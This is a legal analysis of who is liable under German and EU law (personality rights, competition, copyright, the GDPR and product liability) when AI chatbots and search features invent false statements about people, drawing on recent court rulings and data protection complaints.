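The Aachen case began with the same kind of mix-up, but the consequences for the victim were worse. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode claimed the former hospital director had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his post, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and obtained a six-figure severance payment. Nobody had filed a criminal complaint against him. The man AI Mode confused him with had apparently worked at the same hospital, and the newspaper articles it linked to did not name the doctor.

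The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August 2026, the day he found out, and explained the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter of 15 September also failed, and nine days later the court issued its order. The judges did not hear Google first, according to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, a commentary by a German law firm. They considered the case urgent because an unlimited number of people could call up the text and it could seriously damage the doctor's professional honour.

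The judges expressly followed the Munich court on responsibility. They held that AI Mode does more than display other people's pages, because it evaluates and connects them and produces new statements, and that Google must answer for these statements because it provides the feature. But Pfitzer reports that they also relied on Google's knowledge, because the doctor had twice pointed out the error and Google had actively refused to correct it. The order therefore does not show whether he would have won without writing to Google first. He would probably also have won under the stricter test for search results, because AI Mode accused him of a sexual offence that none of the cited articles connected with him, which is about as obvious an error as a complaint can describe.

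The judges wrote in the order that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. That may be true in this case, but it is a poor general test. Chatbots often change their answers when someone contradicts them, so a person who really had been convicted might get the same answer. Reading the linked articles is a better check, as the Munich judges had already suggested.

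The reasoning is not specific to search engines. DFN (2026), a legal newsletter from Germany's national research network, states the general principle that liability for AI-generated content falls on whoever the content can be attributed to as their own statement. A bank or university whose website chatbot invents something about a customer or professor would face the same question.

### The perfume case in Berlin

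Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II described Google's AI texts in almost the opposite way. The published version omits the operator's name, but *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two decisions by the law firm SKW Schwarz, confirms that both were about Google's AI Overviews. The applicant, part of a perfume group, sought an injunction under EU trademark law and German competition law. When users asked for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins), the overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its brands and linked to the sellers.

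The applicant's arguments were similar to those that succeeded in Munich. It argued that Google controls the algorithms, creates new content and presents it prominently as part of its search, and that Google had at least adopted the texts. The Berlin court rejected all of this. It held that a normally informed and attentive user recognises the AI text as a new format for search results that summarises the linked pages, and does not expect Google to write anything of its own. In the court's view, Google did not have to distance itself from the texts, even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source.

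In the court's opinion, Google did not steer the content either. The AI's output depended solely on which published information matched the query according to patterns it had recognised, and nothing indicated that it favoured pages of Google's advertising customers. The court contrasted this with a 2018 BGH case about a shopping site's internal search engine. There the site operator was responsible for its use of a brand name, partly because it had itself produced the selection of results by automatically analysing customers' behaviour.

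That contrast is hard to follow, because Google's system also selects and combines material automatically, and the owners of the linked pages have no more control over the overview than the sellers had over the shopping site's results. A company can shape a system's behaviour through training and instructions without choosing each sentence, and the Berlin judges describe the product as including Google's instructions on how to summarise retrieved pages.

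The competition claim failed because only a competitor could bring it, and a perfume distributor does not compete with a search engine. The court found no indirect competition either, because Google was not paid for naming the imitators and any benefit to them was a side effect.

### How far Munich and Berlin disagree

The outcomes are compatible because the trademark claim depended on whether the output was Google's own commercial communication, which is irrelevant to the personality right. A search engine that reports which perfumes resemble a famous one is hardly advertising perfume, but a false accusation harms its victim just as much when the company has no commercial interest in it.

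The texts also differed in whether their sources supported them. In Berlin, the overviews summarised linked pages that compared the brands with imitations. In Munich, none of the linked pages contained the accusation. The Berlin court's central finding was that the content depends only on what third parties have published. That is plausible for an accurate summary, but it cannot be right for a connection that no third party made.

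The applicant in Berlin had also said it was not accusing Google of failing to act after learning of an infringement, so the court did not rule on liability after a complaint. The publishers and the doctor, by contrast, had both complained.

Yet the two courts assessed the facts differently, though they described the same product and the same reader. The Munich judges held that the reader sees a complete statement and has no reason to check it, while the Berlin judges held that the reader sees a digest of other people's pages. Neither court relied on a survey of users, and judges commonly decide such questions from their own experience. Good evidence on how often people click the links, and whom they believe to be speaking, could therefore influence later cases considerably.

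Even so, the Munich judges relied on more than the reader's impression, because they found that Google's AI had produced the statement itself. Whether Google adopted a statement as its own matters only if someone else wrote it. A court that accepted Berlin's view of the reader could still hold Google responsible for an invented accusation, because Google would not have been passing on anyone else's words.

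The dispute matters most when nobody has yet complained about a falsehood, or when the merits of a complaint are unclear. If Google were only an indirect infringer, it would not be liable in the first situation and often would not be in the second. The Munich case is an example of the second. Google argued that it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies, and that their complaint had not explained why the remaining accusations were untrue. That defence might have succeeded under the 2018 test. It failed because the judges expected Google to compare the text with its sources, which would have shown that the connection was unsupported.

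### Antitrust law as another route

A business can sometimes challenge a false AI text without proving whose statement it is. In a case before the Frankfurt Regional Court, plastic surgeons objected to an AI Overview that discussed penis enlargement but accused no particular doctor. They relied on antitrust law, which forbids dominant companies from unfairly obstructing other businesses.

The court dismissed their application on 10 September 2025 because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports. But the court acknowledged Google's dominance in search and accepted that overviews can affect competition by reducing clicks to websites. It also considered it entirely possible that an objectively incorrect overview could be an unlawful obstruction. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* therefore describes the ruling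 as opening up antitrust law to companies that want to fight false AI texts.

For people whom an AI has accused of something, this is at best a supplement. It requires a dominant operator, so it would be of little use against a small chatbot. The claimant must also be a business whose market position suffers, which rules out, for example, a retired teacher about whom an AI has invented a conviction. It is useful when the text misleads customers about a whole trade without identifying anyone, because the personality right does not cover such cases.

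### Why the hosting exemption does not fit

Online services often respond to such claims by citing the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act. Under this exemption, a company that stores information supplied by its users is not liable for illegal content as long as it does not know about the content and, once it does, quickly removes it or blocks access to it. The exemption exists because forums and video sites could not operate if they had to vouch for every upload.

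An AI answer does not meet the first condition, because the system composes the reply and the user supplies only the question. In Munich no user had provided the sentence connecting the publishers with the other businesses, so Google was not storing it on anyone's behalf. LG München I therefore refused Google the exemption because it was not acting merely as a host. For the same reason, the court did not let Google rely on the rule that a search engine needs to act only after receiving a notice.

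The two kinds of content can appear on the same page. If a user of X copies Grok's sentence about Campact into a post, X is storing a user's post and can invoke the exemption for it. X cannot invoke the exemption for the reply Grok itself published, even though the words are the same.

An AI answer could be seen as other people's information, since the model learned from their texts and the search tool retrieved their pages. This argument has some merit where the system reproduces a passage word for word with a link, but it weakens the further the text departs from its source. Even for a word-for-word passage, a service that stores nothing for the page's author would have difficulty fitting the wording of Article 6.

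Article 6(4) expressly allows national courts to require a service to end or prevent an infringement, so even a host that qualifies for the exemption can face an order. The Munich judges also relied on this provision, following a March 2025 decision of the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt. The exemption matters more for claims for money. Without it, a company that neither wrote a falsehood nor knew of it would have to argue over whether it had taken enough care.

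### Google's objections and the appeal

In a statement to the news site The Decoder, Google described the Munich case as being about "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way overviews display web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that the company did not explain how to tell such an error from the normal operation of the feature. The statement also does not answer the legal point, since newspapers answer for each of their mistakes even though they make them only occasionally.

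The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports two further arguments from Google: that overviews sometimes miss context or misinterpret a page, as traditional search results can, and that people can "dig deeper and verify". But a misleading search result normally consists of the page's own words, so the reader sees what the author wrote and the victim knows whom to sue. The Munich court had already rejected the argument that readers should check for themselves. In Aachen, checking would have been a lot of work even for a careful reader, who would have found articles about a scandal at the right hospital that left out the name.

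Google raised a more serious objection at the hearing but did not support it. A search engine answers enormous numbers of questions about people and firms. If it were in breach from the first false word, its cheapest precaution would be to stop answering questions that combine a name with a word like "scam", and people would lose a useful way to find out about dishonest traders. The size of this risk depends on the legal consequences of the first error. An injunction prohibits particular statements and requires no payment to the victim, although the loser normally bears the legal costs, and a damages claim still requires fault. The pressure to refuse answers would grow considerably if courts allowed claims for money without a prior complaint.

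Requiring the company to check after any specific complaint, even if the error isn't obvious, would remove much of that pressure. It would also have been enough for both the publishers and the doctor. But it would provide no remedy for harm done before the complaint, and victims often learn of an AI falsehood late or never, because it appears only when somebody enters a prompt that produces it. That is the best reason for holding the company responsible from the start.

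The Munich judgment is provisional. Google had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, and it announced that it would. In Aachen, Google can still object to the order and obtain a hearing before the same court. No decision on an appeal or an objection appears to have been published by early December 2026. German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the BGH in preliminary-injunction cases, so the BGH can decide whether its 2013 and 2018 rulings extend to AI answers only if one of these disputes, or a new one, goes through an ordinary lawsuit.

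## Dividing responsibility between developer, deployer, user and platform

Google and xAI trained the models behind their own answers, so the judges in Munich, Aachen and Hamburg did not have to separate the developer from the deployer. In ordinary business use, these roles are often split. A clinic may rent a chatbot from a software firm that builds on a laboratory's model, and a visitor may post the chatbot's answer on a social network. A claimant in Germany does not have to choose between them, because each person who takes part in an interference can be an infringer. The size of each contribution generally does not matter for an order to stop, but liability also depends on whether someone caused the interference or only contributed to it, and on whether the claimant also wants money.

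### A company's own chatbot, and the user who provokes it

A developer that runs its own chatbot is responsible for the output as its deployer, under the reasoning German courts applied to Grok and to Google's AI features. It has a better defence if the user engineered the falsehood. If a man spends an hour coaxing ChatGPT into playing a prosecutor until it accuses his neighbour of theft, it would be odd to treat the accusation as OpenAI's statement rather than his.

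The closest ruling on this problem, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), was about copyright in song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies after its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, using simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by a title. ChatGPT returned recognisable lyrics, some mixed with invented lines. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for any copying.

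The court rejected that argument on 11 November 2025. To decide who has made a copy, German courts borrow the criminal law's test for a perpetrator, which is control of the act (*Tatherrschaft*). The court found that OpenAI had control because it had chosen the training texts, designed the models and operated them, while the prompts only triggered the output and did not dictate its content. The judges contrasted this with internet radio recorders, where the user counts as the maker of the recording because the service only supplies the equipment. They accepted that control could pass to a user who provokes an output, but they did not say what counts as provocation. For some of the queries, GEMA's lawyers had set up custom assistants with the instruction that they were experts on lyrics and could reproduce them in full, but this was evidently not enough to shift control to the user.

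No court appears to have applied this test by analogy to falsehoods about people yet. Copyright liability depends on who made the copy, whereas an order to protect a personality right can also bind people who merely contributed to the interference. Even if control passed to the user, the company might therefore still be an indirect infringer and have to act after a complaint. The facts also differ, because the lyrics existed before anyone asked for them, while a false accusation can take its content from the question. Someone who asks "Why was Dr Weber convicted?" has supplied the claim of a conviction, even though the prompt is short and simple.

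It is uncertain how far such a question would help the company. Google lost both the Munich case, where the search for the publishers' shop included the word "scam", and the Aachen case, where the search paired the doctor's name with "release from duties". A suggestive search term is therefore not enough to shift responsibility, at least where the answer adds new accusations. In its ruling on a clinic's chatbot, discussed below, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm expressly left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with slanted questions.

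GEMA also claimed that ChatGPT violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing garbled texts to them. It lost this claim even though the court found OpenAI responsible for the outputs. For two of the songs, ChatGPT had named the bands and not the lyricists. The other texts were altered versions of the lyricists' own works, while the general personality right protects people against the attribution of works that are not theirs. The error affected only the lyricists' professional lives, where the right gives weaker protection unless the consequences are serious, such as stigmatisation. A company can therefore be responsible for an output that contains an error about a real person without infringing that person's personality right.

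OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report published by the German music site laut.de.

### A business website running a supplier's model

On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic, whether its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr Rick and Dr Nick". The chatbot answered yes and offered to book an appointment. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the website itself had never said they had.

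After a consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent a warning letter, the clinic switched the chatbot off. It then had the chatbot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist), and with a filter that suppressed the word in the output. The clinic admitted the mistake but refused to sign an undertaking, so the association sued. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making the false statements (I-4 UKl 3/25).

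The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided on the answers, and that an outside firm had developed and trained it using only the clinic's own accurate texts. The judges held that the answers were still the clinic's own commercial conduct. They relied on a 2021 BGH ruling about software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, where the company offering the software was responsible although no human worked on the individual document. In the Hamm case, the clinic had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could limit what it told people. The judges saw proof of that control in how easily the clinic had stopped the false answers after the complaint.

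The case concerned unfair-competition law, not personality rights. The chatbot's statements flattered the two doctors but might have misled patients. The association sued on behalf of consumers, as German law allows, and the ban protects them from misleading advertising. Marian Klingebiel, a German lawyer whose summary of the ruling appears in Eckert (2026), *Liability for AI*, thinks the same principle may also apply to personality rights.

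The judges' reasoning on attribution, that the operator sets the system in motion and has enough influence over it, carries over well to personality law, where the question is who caused the interference. It also answers the objection that someone else trained the model. Suppose the clinic's chatbot told a patient that a surgeon in another town had lost his licence. The clinic would have displayed the accusation on its own site, through software it had chosen, and the surgeon could sue the clinic without knowing which laboratory's model the chatbot used. Because he competes with the clinic, he might also be able to use unfair-competition law directly, which prohibits damaging falsehoods about competitors, but a teacher or a former patient could not.

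The clinic cited the BGH's 2013 autocomplete ruling to argue that it had no duty to act before a complaint. The court replied that the concept of the indirect infringer no longer applies in unfair-competition law. The concept still applies in personality law, under which the BGH decided the autocomplete case, so a deployer could raise the argument again in a personality rights case.

The judges added that the clinic would have lost even under the older rules, because patients obviously want to know whether a cosmetic surgeon has a specialist title, the health sector demands particular care, and the clinic could have installed its later safeguards before launch. This alternative reasoning helps a victim only if the falsehood was similarly foreseeable. A clinic can be expected to test what its chatbot says about its own directors, but hardly what it says about every surgeon in the country.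 If the falsehood was not foreseeable, much would depend on whether the court treats the deployer as a direct infringer, since a direct infringer can be ordered to stop even if it could not have foreseen the particular statement.

The ruling helps less with claims for compensation. Unfair-competition law makes a business liable for its contractors even if it was careful itself, but only when the claimant wants an order to stop or remove something. Compensation follows the general rules of the Civil Code. Under section 831, a business is liable for helpers who follow its instructions unless it proves that it chose and supervised them carefully, and the rule usually doesn't cover independent contractors. A surgeon who wants compensation from the clinic would therefore have to show that the clinic itself was careless, for instance because it never tested the chatbot or ignored his complaint.

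The Hamm ruling carries more weight than the orders against Google and xAI in one respect, since a higher court issued it after a full trial. It is also closer to review by the BGH, because the judges allowed an appeal there. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported in June that the judgment was not yet final.

### A user who publishes an output

A user who only reads an invented accusation has done nothing to the person it concerns, and liability begins when the user passes it on. Under section 824 of the German Civil Code, anyone who asserts or spreads a false fact must compensate the victim if the falsehood could endanger the victim's credit, livelihood or career and the speaker knew or should have known that it was false. In a practice case in lecture notes from the Universität Greifswald, the speaker did not know that a credit-damaging claim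 was untrue, which ruled out the crime of knowing defamation but not liability under section 824.

The same section protects some private communications. A speaker who does not know that a statement is false owes no compensation if the speaker or the recipient has a legitimate interest in it. A recruiter who forwards an AI-written profile of a job applicant to a colleague may be covered, but one who posts it publicly probably is not.

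A user can also report an output without endorsing it. According to Universität Greifswald's *Äußerungsrecht* (2024), publishers do not adopt somebody's statement merely by making an editorial decision to include it or by linking to it as further reading. But people can be liable for spreading a statement they have not adopted, so a user needs to distance themselves from it clearly. A blogger does this by writing "ChatGPT falsely accuses this doctor of a crime", but not by posting a screenshot with the comment "interesting". Adding "according to ChatGPT" is weak protection because it identifies the source of the accusation without casting doubt on it.

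Private individuals have a further defence, the lay privilege (*Laienprivileg*). The Federal Constitutional Court established it on 9 October 1991 in a case about critics of the chemical company Bayer (1 BvR 1555/88). Relying on press reports, the critics had publicly accused Bayer of spying on its opponents and financing compliant politicians. People who make damaging factual claims must normally substantiate them. The Court held that a person repeating something outside their own experience can usually meet this requirement by citing uncontradicted press reports that support the claim. Otherwise private citizens could hardly discuss anything they knew only from the newspapers. The protection ends once the report is recognisably outdated or the publisher has retracted it. Journalists cannot rely on it because they are expected to do their own research.

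No published German decision appears to settle whether a chatbot's answer can take the place of the press report. The argument in favour is that many people now look things up by asking an AI, and that private citizens can investigate a company or a public figure no more easily than in 1991. However, the reasons for the privilege apply poorly to chatbots. A newspaper's editors owe a duty of care before they print an accusation. Its report is also public, so the person accused can read and dispute it, and the lack of a denial is some evidence that the report is true. A victim cannot contradict an answer that appeared in one stranger's chat window, so the lack of a denial is no evidence that the answer is true.

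When an AI answer links to news articles, a user who repeats its accusation can rely on an article that supports it, provided that they have opened it. The AI answer adds nothing to the defence. If the article does not support the accusation, the user has no press report to rely on. A colleague of the doctor in Aachen who had followed the links would have found stories that did not name him. It is reasonable to expect users to open a link before repeating that a man has a criminal conviction, because doing so takes little effort. Public AI summaries may deserve more generous treatment than private chats because their victims can find them, but the summaries still lack an editor.

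Even where the privilege applies, it concerns what the speaker must put before the court when the truth is unclear. It does not entitle anyone to keep repeating a statement that has turned out to be false. A user who leaves a post online after learning of the error is in a much worse position than one who posted it in good faith and deleted it at once.

### A downloaded model run by a stranger

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, without the developer seeing the prompts or the answers. A hobbyist could put the model on a website as a "background check" tool, and it could generate a false claim that a local builder was convicted of fraud.

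The hobbyist is the deployer. The reasoning in Hamm applies to him as well as to the clinic, because he started the system and can restrict it or switch it off. He can be liable even though he charges nothing, since the personality right applies against everyone. If he runs the model only for himself and posts its answer about the builder, he is in the same position as any other user who publishes an output. The builder's main difficulty may be identifying him.

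The developer's position is different, because even an indirect infringer must have had the legal power to prevent the interference. The developer cannot alter copies of its model that strangers have downloaded or add a filter to the hobbyist's website. It can correct a later version, but nobody has to install it. Licence terms that forbid defamatory uses give the developer at most a right against the hobbyist, and enforcing them against an anonymous person would be hard. An order to stop the hobbyist's falsehood would therefore require the developer to do something it cannot do.

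The GEMA ruling is hard to apply to most invented falsehoods. The court found that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights contained them, which could make distributing those weights an infringement in itself. An invented conviction, however, normally comes into existence only when the model writes the answer. The comparison is stronger when a model repeats a well-known false story that appeared many times in its training data, but even then it is a considerable stretch to call a file of numbers a statement about the builder.

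### Reaching the developer behind a deployer

A laboratory that rents out access to its model keeps more control than one that publishes the weights, because it can change the model for all its customers or block a particular claim. A victim whose complaint to the deployer has failed may therefore have reason to write to the laboratory. Once the laboratory has received a specific complaint, a court could plausibly treat it as an indirect infringer with a duty to check, though no German ruling appears to have done so for a model running inside someone else's service.

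The argument that the laboratory is a direct infringer draws on the GEMA case, where the court held OpenAI responsible partly because it had chosen the training data and designed the model. But OpenAI had also operated the chatbot. A laboratory that only supplies the model does not know that the clinic's website exists, may never see the question, and does not show the answer to anyone. If attribution depends on putting the system into operation for the public, as in Hamm, the deployer is the better defendant.

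Causation is also hard to prove, because a rented model's answers depend partly on the customer's instructions, documents and settings. The GEMA judgment describes one such setting, temperature, which customers with direct access to the model can adjust. A higher value makes the model choose less likely words more often, so its answers vary more. The clinic in Hamm argued that nobody could establish whether the false answers came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a mixture of these. This did not help the clinic, because it was responsible for the chatbot's answers whatever the cause. A claimant who wants to prove that the laboratory caused the error would have to establish the cause, usually without access to the system.

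To obtain compensation, the claimant must also show that the laboratory breached a duty of care. German courts have long required manufacturers to design products safely, warn of remaining dangers and monitor products after sale. These duties rest on Section 823 of the Civil Code, which also protects personality, so courts could extend them to false statements about people. The duty could not require laboratories to eliminate such statements. According to the GEMA judgment, researchers have found no complete solution to hallucinations, and a standard that nobody can meet would amount to liability without fault, as Judge Cason objected in the Walters case.

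A court would have to ask which measures a careful developer would have taken. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) review the options under American law, including retrieving sources before answering, training further on human feedback, checking output as it is produced, and declining to answer when the model lacks reliable information. They report that an earlier version of ChatGPT accused Lemley, a law professor, of misappropriating trade secrets, while a newer one did not. They suggest that the model may have linked him with the offence because he writes about the subject. A developer's choices can therefore affect such errors, but an improved later version does not prove that the developer was negligent with the earlier one. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley reject both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to reward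 investment in specific safeguards. German negligence law could accommodate that approach, because it compares the cost of a precaution with the danger it averts.

A deployer that has lost in court can try to recover its costs from its supplier, and the outcome depends largely on their contract. A written promise that the chatbot will state the doctors' qualifications correctly would make the claim easy, but suppliers commonly warn in their standard terms that output may be wrong, and cap their liability. German law limits such clauses. For instance, a supplier cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. A deployer would still struggle to call a hallucination a breach of contract if both sides knew that the model could produce one and the deployer did no testing. None of these clauses binds the victim, who never agreed to them, so the victim can still claim against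 the deployer.

### What EU product liability law adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving fault. Member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It settles an old doubt by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a victim could in principle sue both the firm that makes a clinic's software and the laboratory that built the AI model in it.

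Reputational harm does not trigger this liability. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss and privacy infringements as independent grounds for a claim. A builder who loses customers because a chatbot invented a fraud conviction would get no compensation under it. Only natural persons can claim, so companies such as the Munich publishers could not use it.

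The directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury, which leaves a narrow opening for claims over AI-generated falsehoods. A teacher who developed clinical depression after an AI system described her as a child abuser could argue that the system was defective and had made her ill. She could then claim the resulting financial losses and, where national law provides for it, compensation for suffering. She would have to prove the illness, the defect and the link between them, although the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect or causation in some difficult cases. The defendant might also object that the directive does not treat information as a product, so a false sentence is not itself a defective product. She could reply that the software that generated the sentence is a product, and courts will have to decide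 whether that is enough.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An open-weight model from a volunteer group would normally be exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product would still be liable as that product's manufacturer.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 for fault-based compensation claims, would have suited these cases better. It could have covered any damage that national law recognises, including damage to personality, rather than only physical injury and damage to property. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw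 no agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year.

Victims of AI falsehoods seeking damages from a developer must therefore prove fault and causation under national law. The presumption would have helped them most against developers that supply models to others, where the cause of an error is hardest to trace. It would have made little difference to injunctions, which the proposal did not cover.

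### The platform, and the roles side by side

When a user posts a false AI answer on a social network, the network is an indirect infringer and can invoke the hosting exemption until it learns of the illegal post. A politician's suit against Meta raises the question whether the network must then also find and remove copies without a separate notice for each (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*). Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* that the EU's Court of Justice is now to clarify important points in that case.

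The table sets out the position in German law, including points that courts have not yet settled.

| Role | Basis of liability | Is fault necessary? | Is prior notice necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own chatbot | Direct infringer | No for an order to stop, yes for compensation | Unsettled: the Hamburg court required none, the Munich court left the question open |
| Deployer using a supplier's model | Direct infringer, if courts extend the Hamm reasoning to personality rights | No for an order to stop, yes for compensation | Not on the Hamm reasoning, but the BGH has yet to rule |
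| User who publishes an output | Asserting or spreading a falsehood | No for an order to stop, yes for compensation | No |
| Stranger running a downloaded model | As a deployer if others can use it, as a user if the stranger publishes its output | No for an order to stop, yes for compensation | No, if courts follow the Hamm reasoning |
| Developer of a model that others run | At most an indirect infringer; breach of a duty of care for compensation | No for an order to stop, though it must have breached a duty to check; yes for compensation, except under product liability law | Probably yes for an order to stop |
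| Platform storing a user's post | Indirect infringer, with the hosting exemption | No for an order to stop, though it must have breached a duty to check; yes for compensation | Normally yes |

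## Using data protection law against a false output

The German rulings on AI answers rest on personality, competition, trademark or copyright law. People can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on handling personal information, when an AI system writes something false about them. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and Norway applies it too. Every participating country has a public authority that must handle complaints free of charge. Several people have complained to these authorities about chatbots since 2023, but no authority appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's falsehood about someone breaks the law.

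### A false sentence as personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information does not have to be true, since otherwise a right to have inaccurate data corrected would make no sense. Google's AI Mode output saying that the doctor in Aachen had a criminal conviction was therefore personal data about him, although the conviction belonged to another man.

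The GDPR imposes its duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that trains a chatbot and offers it to the public is the controller for both activities. A clinic that puts a supplier's chatbot on its website is normally the controller for what the chatbot tells visitors, while the model's developer remains responsible for its training. The GDPR doesn't apply to a user who asks a question for purely private purposes, but it may apply if the user posts the answer publicly.

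Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given its purposes for processing them. This duty applies even if nobody complains. Article 16 gives individuals a right to correction. Article 17 adds a right to erasure, for instance of unlawfully processed data, but not where freedom of expression and information requires the processing. The person writes to the controller, which normally has a month to respond, and can then complain to an authority or go to court. The authority can order changes, restrict the processing, or impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

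Only natural persons have these rights, so the Munich publishers and Campact could not have used them. A managing director named in an AI-generated accusation can use them for the statement about himself, but not for statements about his firm. The GDPR does not protect the dead, whereas Marlene Dietrich's heir enforced Dietrich's personality right in 1999.

### What the GDPR adds to a personality claim

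The GDPR covers errors that are too slight for personality law. A wrong birth date, for example, is inaccurate personal data even though it hardly impairs anyone's claim to define their own social image.

Data protection law may also cover answers that nobody else has seen, which may not infringe the personality right. It does not require an audience, because a company already processes data about a person when its system generates a sentence about them.

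The claim is also easier to prove. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a controller may ask a person requesting a correction for relevant and sufficient evidence. An official document will usually be enough for a birth date or an invented conviction. The person does not have to show a risk of repetition.

Finally, Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to available information about its source, which could explain how an error arose. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint by someone who in June 2023 asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. In October 2024, after the Commission had stepped in, OpenAI sent a copy of the data it held, which did not satisfy the complainant. In November it explained that its training data was not linked to identities or indexed by person. It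 could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, and had not found the complainant's, but it could not find everything that related to them. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The Commission then invited the complainant to object if they were not satisfied, heard nothing more, treated the dispute as settled and closed the file in May 2025. OpenAI's promise did not cover models it had already trained, and an email address is of little help in finding the source of a false story.

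### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

In April 2024 noyb, a data protection organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure because ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was not possible. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too.

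OpenAI had given the Italian authority a different account of its abilities in November 2023. It said that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and excluded the personal information from outputs if that was not enough. The two accounts are compatible only if a date of birth was one of the things OpenAI could not correct.

Austria's authority tried to mediate, then concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction. According to the case log *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached an Irish complaints unit in January 2025 and was still pending in December 2025.

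Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and came close to their age difference. He told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that he was most frightened that somebody could read the text and believe it.

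OpenAI answered Holmen's complaint with a standard reply, so on 20 March 2025 noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian authority. noyb based the complaint on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) rather than the individual rights to correction and erasure. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it suggested a fine. OpenAI told the BBC that the output came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb accepts that a newer version, which searches the web, is probably less likely to repeat the story, although the original conversation still exists.

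Both complaints depend on how much accuracy the GDPR requires. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf argues that a company may not use a system to generate data about individuals if it cannot make the results accurate. Her reading follows from the words "shall be accurate", but it would prohibit almost any language model from writing about people. OpenAI can point to the words "every reasonable step", because no known method removes all errors. This second reading seems better for an error that nobody could have expected, since newspapers and credit agencies also make mistakes and the GDPR does not forbid them to operate. It is a poor defence once a person has reported a specific falsehood, because the company then knows what to correct.

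A company might also argue that a false answer is accurate enough because its system is meant to generate plausible text, not to inform. In May 2024, a task force of European authorities observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate whatever its purpose, and that warning them about errors does not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle. The company's stated purpose therefore matters less than what it offers the public. A story that a user requests as fiction is different, because nobody is using it as information about the person.

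In June 2025 the Irish authority took the lead in Holmen's case as well. According to noyb, whose log shows no later step, the case was still pending in November 2026, twenty months after the complaint. The Irish authority probably has little time to spare. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts rose by 45% in 2025, largely because people now use language models to draft their complaints.

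### The reporter whom Copilot made an offender

Martin Bernklau reported for decades on criminal trials in and around Tübingen, in south-western Germany. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about himself. It presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse, and gave out his address.

The public prosecutor declined to pursue his criminal complaint because no human had written the text. The false answers disappeared after Bavaria's data protection authority took the matter up with Microsoft, but similar ones appeared within days. Accounts from August 2024 include no decision by a court or an authority.

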